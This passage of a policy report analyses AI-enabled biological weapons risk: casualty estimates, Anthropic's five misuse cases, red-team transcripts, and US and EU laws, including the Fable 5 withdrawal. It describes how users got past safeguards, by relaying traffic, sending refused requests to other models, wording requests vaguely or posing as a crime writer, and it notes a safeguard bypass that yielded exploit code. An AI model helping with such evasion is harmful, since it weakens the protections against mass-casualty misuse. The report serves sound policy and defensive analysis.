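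Critics can fairly say that Righetti's figure of "0.15% a year" looks like a measurement but is closer to an educated guess. It would be more honest to give the result as "between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 70 each year". Even that range is probably too narrow, because it reflects uncertainty about the six factors but not the possibility that multiplying these six factors is the wrong way to model the problem.

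### Rare, extreme events

The average harm from an attack can also depend mostly on an unlikely outcome. Righetti gave reviewers a simplified example in which an epidemic has a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. The average is a little over a million deaths, and about 96% of it comes from the least likely outcome. Someone who considered only the other two would underestimate the average by a factor of more than 20.

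With real epidemics, too, the deadliest account for much of the average death toll. Most of the sources Righetti consulted implied an average of between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people reduced that to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. So an analyst's estimate of the expected harm from an attack depends heavily on the probability they give to one worse than almost anything in recorded history.

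GovAI's headline figures are medians of the simulated results. Half the simulations gave fewer than about 2,000 deaths a year, but a few gave far more. If the results follow a log-normal distribution, as data of this kind usually do, the published range implies an average of roughly 8,000 deaths a year, about four times the median. A policymaker who wants expected harm in the statistical sense needs the average, but that is also the figure that depends most on the extreme cases, about which the least is known.

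### Why use numbers at all

The best reply to these objections is that people who refuse to estimate the risk still have to guess at it. A company that releases a powerful biology model without safeguards is guessing that attempts, success rates and casualties multiply to a small number, while a government that blocks the release is guessing that they don't. Writing the guesses down lets other people find the one they disagree with. Vogel and Righetti, for example, could accept the same six factors and argue only about how many graduates could make a virus.

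Explicit numbers can also be useful when some of them are badly wrong. If Righetti has overestimated willingness to try by a factor of ten in every group, the estimates with and without AI are both ten times too high, but AI still multiplies the risk by seven. This makes the ratio more reliable than either estimate. But the ratio isn't enough to decide whether safeguards are worth their cost, because that also depends on the number of extra deaths, which would be about 1,200 a year instead of 12,000.

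The reply is a better argument for making estimates than for relying on them. Anterola and colleagues' refusal to give a number is reasonable if the number would automatically trigger a legal duty, since a company could dispute every input. GovAI's range is more useful for deciding which dangers to investigate, as long as the number is always reported with the range.

### What would narrow the range

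Intent matters most and is the hardest factor to study. Security services could help by publishing yearly totals of the biological plots they have stopped or investigated, without details of the cases. The totals could include attempts with poisons such as ricin, which are more common and would give some idea of how many plots the public record misses. Biologists with doctorates account for most of GovAI's baseline, so even a rough figure for that group would help.

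Laboratory success is easier to measure, and repeated uplift trials would narrow the uncertainty about it. Those trials should record both how many people succeed and how quickly. Righetti estimates that only about 32% of would-be attackers who put in a month's work would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. The experts' forecasts imply that most of the science graduates who could make a virus today would need at least a year. An AI system that shortened the work to three months could therefore enable many more people to make one than a system that only improved the odds of those who persist.

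Authorised tests of DNA-order screening would show how much it hinders an attacker in practice. The chance that a released virus would spread is harder to study, because the experiments would be dangerous and the results could help an attacker. Experts in the 2025 survey split into two camps on whether a suitable virus design is already known, and much of the evidence is, for good reason, not public. The possible death toll is better understood because there are centuries of natural epidemics to study, but more data on ordinary epidemics would do little to narrow the estimates for extreme ones.

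## Whether real cases can be told apart from ordinary research

What people ask chatbots to do gives some evidence of their intent, which no test of a model can measure. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a threat report published on 10 September 2026, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support a biological weapon. As far as Anthropic knows, no private company had published such evidence before. Anthropic withheld the countries and institutions, and said it was not asserting that any of the scientists meant harm.

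### Anthropic's five cases

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and joint pain, and the pain sometimes lasts for months. The applicants proposed *gain-of-function* research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. They wanted to make the virus spread more easily and evade the immune system better. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further.

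Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in places where Claude isn't available. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a service that keeps no record of conversations. Its developer also had another company's model handle requests that Claude refused. Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the relay networks, and told other AI companies and government authorities, but the operator was back within days. Later material suggested that the research had gone beyond a proposal, and described the changes as removing functions from the virus. That description may be accurate, or it may have been worded to get past the filters. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be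 weaponised."

In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how the virus adapts to mammals and causes severe disease. The researcher hid behind American servers and an email address with a computer-generated name. The plan involved changes linked to airborne spread, and the data suggested that the group probably had the virus. But the researcher seemed to work at a credible institution, and such studies can help scientists recognise a natural pandemic strain early. Classifiers blocked the work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used two weaker ones. Anthropic judged their help to be mainly clerical. The plan was at a very early stage, so it is unclear whether the group ever did the experiments.

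The orthopoxvirus case involved a reseller that passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox and mpox viruses, at a laboratory with state ties. The applicant wanted to identify genes that help the virus resist immune defences, and to confirm that removing one makes the virus weaker. The classifiers allowed this, partly because the aim was to weaken the virus. But knowing what the gene does could equally help someone strengthen a virus, and Anthropic could not tell whether anyone intended to do so.

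The other two cases involved toxins, which don't spread from person to person. One researcher catalogued venom components and built a system for redesigning them, with the stated goal of finding painkillers and antidepressants. Some of the components could also lead to paralysing agents. The other researcher redesigned toxins, mostly for medical purposes, and worked on a protein from a haemorrhagic fever virus. This researcher wrote progress reports with Claude and told it to describe the toxin and viral proteins vaguely.

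Both toxin projects had state support. Anthropic could not establish whether they would lead to medicines or weapons. It banned the accounts because they used Claude from an unsupported region, not because it had found that the researchers misused biology.

The people in these cases were working scientists, unlike the novice in the standard scenario, so the cases are evidence about what AI adds to skilled teams, which is the concern behind Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. The help looks modest so far. Drafting a grant application in an hour saves a lot of writing, but somebody still has to fund the project and do the experiments. None of the five cases involved a Mythos or Fable model.

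### Weapons programme or public health

Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, thinks it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret weapons programme. The pathogens already cause disease in parts of the world, so there are good reasons to study them. The involvement of a military institute isn't proof of such a programme either, because the US armed forces also study diseases that threaten their troops. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes him as saying it is "not possible to determine what, if any, relationship" the research had to a state weapons programme.

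His argument about existing diseases fits chikungunya and bird flu better than the redesigned toxins. To judge whether a project belongs to a weapons programme, Koblentz would look at:

- the researcher's publication record and interests
- the institution and its affiliations
- the project's funding
- other evidence that the country has an active biological weapons programme.

Anthropic published little of this, partly because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. So outsiders can't use Koblentz's list to check the cases.

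Others who read the report before publication were more alarmed. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, according to Volz. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw them as real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens.

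Both go further than Anthropic, which says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat from people using Claude. Weber also argues Russia, China and North Korea are still developing prohibited weapons. If so, a military virology project in one of those countries deserves more suspicion than the same project in Sweden. This reasoning is sound, but the public doesn't know which countries were involved.

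### Why evading the block is a weak sign

Anthropic also checked 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential, though Anthropic didn't say how many. News coverage could make this sound worse than it was. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, describes all of the roughly 35 efforts as involving potentially concerning activity. Gounder writes that the orthopoxvirus researcher wanted to help the viruses dodge immune defences, although the application was about weakening the viruses.

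Koblentz accepts that getting around Anthropic's controls could show a wish for secrecy, which can be a sign of a weapons programme. It could also mean that scientists wanted the best tools for their work. Another biosecurity expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, thought the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers seeking the same help colleagues in the United States and Europe already get.

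Anyone who uses Claude in a blocked country has to get around the block, so doing so can't distinguish a vaccine researcher there from a weapons scientist. Sending refused questions to another model is only slightly more informative, since biologists whose legitimate questions are refused have the same reason to do it.

The vague progress reports are better evidence, because nobody needs to disguise a toxin's identity to get access to a chatbot. The researcher was apparently hiding something, though it could have been a patentable drug.

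Even good signs don't prove much when weapons projects are rare. Suppose one of the 35 projects belonged to a weapons programme, and that unexplained secrecy occurs in 80% of weapons projects and 20% of civilian ones. A secretive project would then have about an 11% chance of being the weapons project. If it also had a military sponsor, and that sign was equally informative and independent of the first, the chance would rise to about 32%, so an analyst who accused every project with both signs would still be wrong about two times in three.

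A scientist's sincere explanation may not settle the question either. The Soviet organisation Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Anthropic cites an account by Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, of scientists who learned the real purpose only after they were promoted to an inner circle. A scientist in such a programme could tell Claude the truth as they knew it and still be helping to build a weapon.

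Weapons that have no peaceful counterpart are easier to recognise. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group hid its goals and split the work into separate sessions, but it test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to work out why the test had apparently failed. None of the five biology cases includes such clear evidence of purpose.

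### What a frightening transcript proves

When scientists test a chatbot by pretending to be attackers, the uncertainty is about what its answers would add to a real plot. Some of these scientists shared more than a dozen chatbot conversations with a New York Times reporter for *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026).

An AI company hired the Stanford microbiologist David Relman to test a chatbot before its release. One evening in the summer of 2025, the chatbot explained how to make a notorious pathogen resistant to treatment and how to release it, and identified a security lapse in a large public transport system. Relman was so shaken that he went for a walk. He said it was answering questions "that I hadn't thought to ask it". The company added some safeguards, which Relman considered insufficient. A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the chatbot.

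Other transcripts came from models that were already public. A scientist in the American Midwest asked Google's Deep Research how to make a virus that had once caused a pandemic, and received an answer of about 8,000 words. The scientist thought the answer contained errors but could still significantly help someone with bad intentions. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on subjects such as spreading biological agents and harming livestock. Esvelt sometimes posed as a crime writer or an ethicist.

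The three companies told The New York Times that the conversations lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Google said its newest models would no longer answer the request for the virus instructions.

A transcript like Relman's shows that a model will discuss an attack and that its answers can alarm an expert. That is a serious failure of safeguards, since the model should have refused. But the transcript doesn't show that the plan would work, or that the model gave Relman anything he couldn't have found with a search engine. Relman and Esvelt are also specialists who know what to ask, while a novice may not. Still, if a chatbot's answers include unprompted points that even Relman hadn't considered, they might make up for some of what a novice doesn't know to ask.

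Another problem is that nobody has said how many dull or useless conversations the scientists had for each one they shared. The most dangerous details are also secret, so readers have to trust the experts who saw them.

The New York Times showed the transcripts to seven experts. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared making a virus to taking apart and reassembling a Swiss watch. He doubted that an amateur could do it and was more worried about experienced people using AI. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was an "enormous difference" between plausible text and what someone would need to act.

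Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, said that experienced attackers may find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make the virus. The logistical advice in some transcripts could help them refine their plans. The laboratory trials tested novices on parts of making a virus but not on releasing it. If Kuhn is right, those trials could miss the help that matters most to a trained attacker.

A company could make this evidence much stronger without publishing anything dangerous. Experts could read one plan written with the chatbot and another written with only a search engine, without knowing which was which, and count the fatal errors in each, a measure Anthropic used in its trial of Mythos Preview. Far fewer errors in the chatbot plan would be evidence of uplift, unlike an expert's shock at reading a single plan.

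In 2025 police in Gujarat, India, arrested a 35-year-old doctor and accused him of trying to extract the poison ricin for an Islamic State attack. A lead investigator told The New York Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, the information was already online. If the police and OpenAI are both right, the doctor was planning to kill people, but AI added little to what he could have found elsewhere. The alleged link to a terrorist group makes this case a threat, and analysts could not have learned of it from a chatbot's answers alone.

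### Who sees the conversations and who knows the people

As Hersman and Nelson point out, AI companies see the conversations, but governments hold the intelligence on who is behind them. Even the companies' view is incomplete. The chikungunya researchers' platform used a service that kept no records and sent some of their questions to another developer's model. Gounder points out that Anthropic didn't say which model that was or whether it answered.

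Ken McCallum, the head of the UK's domestic security service, MI5, warned in his annual speech on 13 October 2026 that AI could "change the stakes" on biological weapons, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026). EconoTimes reports that he also said the outcome he feared had not yet occurred.

Reports of the speech differ on how far terrorists have got with AI in general. Khanna (2026), in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, writes that they are already exploiting it to improve their attacks. Adler (2026), in *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat*, quotes the speech as describing "terrorists seeking to exploit AI to improve reconnaissance and attack methodologies", a weaker claim that is evidence of intent but not of success.

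MI5 knows things about people that no AI company does. McCallum said an investigation of a 13-year-old right-wing extremist in the UK had helped a foreign partner prevent a lethal attack, according to Anadolu's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief*. His warning about biological weapons therefore deserves some weight, although outsiders can't check its basis.

MI5 has also set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which draws on the AI Security Institute and other agencies. Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism, endorses the centre in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026). It brings together people who understand the models and people who understand the terrorists, but it doesn't by itself give either group access to the conversations, which companies hold.

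### The fusion centre proposal

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) proposes an AI threat fusion centre to close this gap in the United States. A fusion centre is an office where separate organisations combine what they know about a threat. Hersman argues that biology badly needs one. Cyberattacks are common, and governments and companies already have ways to exchange information about them. Biological misuse is rare, much of the relevant intelligence is highly classified, and no comparable channel exists.

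Hersman also points to June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for more than two weeks. The two sides had no shared facts or agreed procedure, so they improvised the rules. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has similarly called for a single federal point for information about AI risks, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants the government to share intelligence with AI developers.

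The chikungunya case shows what a centre could add. Anthropic had the grant application and knew that the work involved a military institute. An intelligence agency might know whether that institute had a secret weapons section or a long record of vaccine research. Either fact would help an analyst more than many more messages to Claude would. Anthropic passed its findings to the authorities, but the company would also need information from them to learn from such cases.

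Agencies have reasons not to ask a company about a particular laboratory. Asking reveals the agency's interest, and a leak could warn the laboratory or expose an informant.

The privacy risks are also considerable. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, politics and unpublished research. Anthropic found that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, apparently without telling the customers. An American centre with broad access to Claude's records could therefore read messages from people who never knowingly used it.

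A false accusation could harm an innocent scientist more than the loss of privacy. In 2002 the US attorney general publicly named Steven Hatfill, a former Army researcher, as a "person of interest" in the anthrax letters case. Hatfill had nothing to do with the letters, and the government settled his lawsuit in 2008 for about $5.8 million. A foreign virologist who lost a visa or a research partner because of a chatbot log might never learn why. In the orthopoxvirus case, more than a dozen customers unconnected with the application could also have come under suspicion because of the account.

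Governments can be wrong about whole countries too. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, relying mainly on an informant who had made them up.

A centre could limit the damage by starting with institutions, and by requiring a judge's approval before anyone saw a person's name or conversations. Waiting for approval might be unacceptable if a terrorist seemed close to an attack, so the centre would need an emergency procedure. But the projects Anthropic described would take months or years, so a delay of a few days would rarely matter.

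### Evidence that would separate the readings

The same organism can have good and bad uses, so the treaty that bans biological weapons prohibits holding agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". An analyst can therefore learn more from the circumstances of an experiment than from the experiment itself.

| Question | Ordinary research | Weapons programme | Who is most likely to know |
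|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to the results? | The group publishes or patents them | They disappear or go only into secret reports | Other scientists |
| What does the group do next? | It develops a vaccine, drug or diagnostic test | It makes unexplained quantities or works on storage and release | Intelligence agencies, and sometimes AI companies |
| Who directs the work? | A university, health agency or declared defence project | A hidden military or intelligence body | Intelligence agencies |
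| What is the group hiding? | Only its use of a blocked chatbot | The agent, the staff or the purpose | AI companies |
| Does the country have a weapons programme? | No independent evidence of one | Defectors or other sources describe one | Intelligence agencies |

None of these answers is conclusive alone, because drug companies also keep secrets and defensive laboratories sometimes study how an agent spreads. Work on large-scale production and release should count most, because few civilian projects need both. Anthropic reported neither in any of its five cases, so ordinary research, some of it risky, is the likelier explanation for most of them. The chikungunya project is the hardest to dismiss because it involved a military institute and plans to make a virus more harmful. Evidence that the institute was also preparing to produce and spread the virus would justify Weber's description,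 while a published vaccine study from the same group would support Koblentz's caution.

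## Where laws and government orders set the line

Analysts can leave a case like the chikungunya project undecided, but legislators must decide in advance which AI models and events a law will cover. Some official texts set the line by what a model can do, and others by how many people an attack could kill. Most also use the amount of computing power that went into training, which is the easiest criterion to measure but the least informative about danger.

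### Order 14110 and the barrier for non-experts

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, introduced the term "dual-use foundation model." The term covers a large general-purpose model that is very good, or could easily be modified to be very good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's best-known example was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also listed powerful automated cyberattacks and evading human control through deception.

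This was a test of uplift, but it did not quantify "substantially" or set a baseline or a minimum number of deaths. A model met the definition regardless of its safeguards, so a company could not remove it from the category by filtering its answers.

In practice, the order used computing power to decide which models to cover. Until officials worked out a better test, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as additions). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousandth as much. Companies had to tell the government about their training, how they protected the weights and how the model had done in safety tests, but they did not need permission to release a model.

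President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI policy, marks it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The revocation also removed the separate threshold for biological models, and neither the state laws nor the EU rules described below have an equivalent. This gap matters because specialised biological design tools could help skilled attackers most, and many of these tools are too small or too narrow to fall under laws written for chatbots.

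### California and New York count casualties

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a *catastrophic risk* by its results. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

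- giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 excludes information that is already public in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion writes a marginal risk test into law, with a baseline that doesn't rise when a company releases a better chatbot.

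The phrase "expert-level" makes SB 53 narrower than Biden's order in one respect. A chatbot with the knowledge of a competent graduate student might help a novice a great deal without giving expert-level help. SB 53 is broader in another respect, because it covers help given to anyone, including trained scientists.

The cyber category has a larger gap. If a criminal directs an AI model through each step of an attack on a hospital network and 60 patients die, the attack may not count, because a person was supervising the model. No one was supervising OpenAI's models in this way when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but nobody has reported deaths or damage near the law's thresholds.

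California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and publish summaries of those assessments when they release a new model. A developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services if a catastrophic risk results in harm, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

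SB 53 lets each company choose its own capability thresholds and doesn't forbid releasing a model that exceeds them. A company that published weak thresholds and kept to them could comply.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, and barred companies from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing changes with the legislature. The amended act largely adopts California's definition, including its threshold of 50, and drops the ban. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main practical difference from California's SB 53 is that developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

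### The EU has no casualty figure

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. Systemic risks are specific to the most capable models, can spread widely, and could significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have systemic risk, so one trained with 3 × 10²⁵ would come under the EU rules but not the American state laws.

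Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

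A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds detail to the act. Companies can follow it to show that they comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories must always assess four systemic risks: CBRN attacks or accidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The CBRN risk includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, as in Biden's order, but also significantly increasing the damage they could do. The second part covers actors who had already overcome those barriers, such as a state laboratory or a trained virologist.

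Signatories must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds it. As in California, the company sets the level, but it must also explain its reasoning to the EU's AI Office, which can challenge it.

The act's definition of a serious incident is much wider than its definition of systemic risk. A single death qualifies if an AI system led to it directly or indirectly, so a suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot could count if the chatbot contributed to it. The EU separates harmful outputs from dangerous capabilities earlier, when companies decide which risks to test for, and not when they report incidents. Even at that earlier stage, it groups manipulation with biological weapons.

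### Thirty deaths under each rule

Suppose three people without scientific training spend months asking a chatbot how to make a poison and what went wrong with each failed batch. They release the poison in a crowded building, killing 30 people and seriously injuring 10 but causing little property damage. Investigators find that the chatbot gave expert-level help that the group could not have found elsewhere, and that the model was large enough to fall under all the laws.

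| Text | Figure | Does the attack meet it? | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (revoked) | No casualty figure | The deaths would not matter, but the help to non-experts would | Report on the model's training, security and tests |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | No, because the total is 40 | No incident report on these facts |
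| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same as California | No | No incident report on these facts |
| EU AI Act and code | One death | Yes | Report within 10 days under the code |

Eleven more serious injuries would bring the total to 51 and make the attack reportable in California. The developer would also have to report the attack if the group had used a stolen copy of the model, even if the help and the number of deaths were the same. SB 53 requires a report when the theft of a model's weights leads to any death or injury.

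SB 53 also requires companies to assess future risks, which makes the American result less odd. A poison that killed 30 people in one building might kill 60 in a fuller one, so the developer would have strong evidence of a foreseeable risk above the threshold. It would then have to address that risk as it promised in its published framework. But the state might first learn of the chatbot's role from the police or the newspapers.

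A threshold of 50 casualties is low compared with the companies' own policies. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for example, starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Any casualty threshold will seem arbitrary to people just below it, but having one keeps an agency from having to investigate every AI-assisted crime. That is a good reason to limit who must publish safety frameworks, but a weaker one to limit incident reports, which take little work and are how a government would notice a smaller attack that came before a larger one.

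### Order 14409 and classified cyber tests

The federal government had no comparable system until Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Anthropic had announced in April that Claude Mythos Preview had unusually strong hacking abilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is almost entirely about cyberattacks, and much of it concerns defending government systems and finding software flaws. Its main provisions on AI models set up a classified process for testing how well models can hack. A model above a certain level becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence and protects sensitive US systems, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

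A developer can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". The government helps to choose these partners, which are organisations that get a model early, for example to strengthen the defences of banks or power companies. The public release may come later still. For example, a developer might give the government access on 1 March, give trusted partners access on 31 March and open the model to everyone in May.

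The order explicitly does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. Outsiders also cannot tell where it sets the line. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the order has no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The paper also objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no independent expert able to catch mistakes.

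There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret. If the hacking tasks were published, developers would know what to train for, and adversaries might learn which weaknesses worry the NSA. These concerns justify hiding the questions more than the rules, because a government can say, without publishing the test, what kind of attack on what kind of target puts a model over the line.

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its early August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It did not publish the framework. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who can see it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The last question matters because the UK's AI Security Institute does some of the best public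 testing of American models.

### No US duty to test for biology

Order 14409 does not mention biology or chemistry. A model with mediocre hacking skills would not qualify as a covered frontier model, even if it were exceptionally good at guiding virus experiments. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, has said that no US policy requires companies to evaluate their models for biological risks.

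The federal centre that tests AI models for biosecurity and chemical weapons risks does so under voluntary agreements. California's SB 53 comes closer to a requirement, since it makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including help with biological weapons. But it doesn't specify a test, a standard of evidence or an outside evaluator, so a company could satisfy it with a quick set of exam questions that nearly every leading model now passes.

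European rules give American companies a firmer duty to test for biological risks than American rules do. The AI Act applies to any developer that offers its model in the EU, and its code of practice requires signatories to test for CBRN risks and send the AI Office a report on each model. The AI Office may therefore be legally entitled to biological test results that no American agency can demand.

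The order doesn't provide for any biological tests, although companies already run some before each release. Starting with cyber makes practical sense, because realistic tests are quicker and safer there than in biology and real attacks are already happening, but that doesn't explain why the order leaves out biological tests entirely.

### How Anthropic's models were withdrawn

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order. On 12 June, the government sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

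The government described the danger only in general terms. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* by Freifeld and Shepardson, who saw a copy. Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. By these accounts, the letter identified who might misuse the models but not what the models would let them do that they couldn't already do.

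The immediate cause was a report from Amazon. According to Tech Policy Press, Amazon researchers had found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. Using this method, the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Most of what the public knows about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play it down. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. It also reports that every model Anthropic tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, the Amazon report showed almost no uplift over tools a foreign intelligence service could already use.

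The government may still have had reason to worry. A successful bypass is evidence about a model's safeguards more than its abilities, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic also expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak. An official could reasonably have thought that a small hole found within days of release meant larger ones would follow. But no tester had found a larger one by the end of June, and the public evidence includes no government estimate of how likely one was.

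The ban was also too broad. It was aimed at military intelligence services in a few countries, but it cut off access to the models for American hospitals and for software engineers in allied countries. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that it was hampering defensive work, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

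The government eased the controls on 26 June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, share information about jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick's letter lifting the controls cited Anthropic's commitments to coordinate with the government, according to Cyber Security News. Anthropic says government testers found both the old and new safeguards extremely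 strong. If the testers thought that about the old safeguards, the new classifier can't have been the main reason for ending the ban.

In effect, the government acted as a precaution, on a suspicion and without a threshold. It relented when the company became more cooperative, and neither side published a finding that the models were above or below any level of danger. The publicly known reasons for the government's action did not include biology, although Anthropic had just described Mythos 5 as close to its CB-2 threshold for new weapons.

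### Is it a licensing system?

Within two weeks of the ban, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June, but instead gave it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI released the model broadly after Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the company "the green light".

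In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who also wrote the October analysis of the unpublished framework, argues that the order, the ban and OpenAI's delay together have the same effect as a licensing system, in which a company needs permission before it can sell something. His reason is that every developer now knows what can happen to one that doesn't cooperate. The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank that often criticizes Trump, but the same view has support on the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as a de facto, involuntary system for approving models, which its author had predicted when Trump signed the order.

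The events don't quite prove the claim. The Commerce Department used export control powers separate from the order, and OpenAI agreed to a request it could in theory have refused. One ban and one delay are a small sample. Still, a company planning a release would be foolish to ignore them, and its lawyers would probably advise it to get informal approval first.

In some ways this is worse for companies than an ordinary licence. Licence applicants usually know the standard and can appeal against a refusal, but here the standard is secret and how to appeal is unclear. Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines a White House that gives one political party's committee early access to a powerful model as a "trusted partner" and denies it to the other party's. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened. But Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department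 over military uses of its models, so outsiders had some reason to wonder whether security was the only motive.

Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. The critics and the company therefore mostly object to how the government used its power. The EU has already written such a power into law, though its process is new and largely untested.

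### The White House Accord

The administration's next step was voluntary again. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. It asks companies that train and deploy the most advanced models to set up four layers of control, described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

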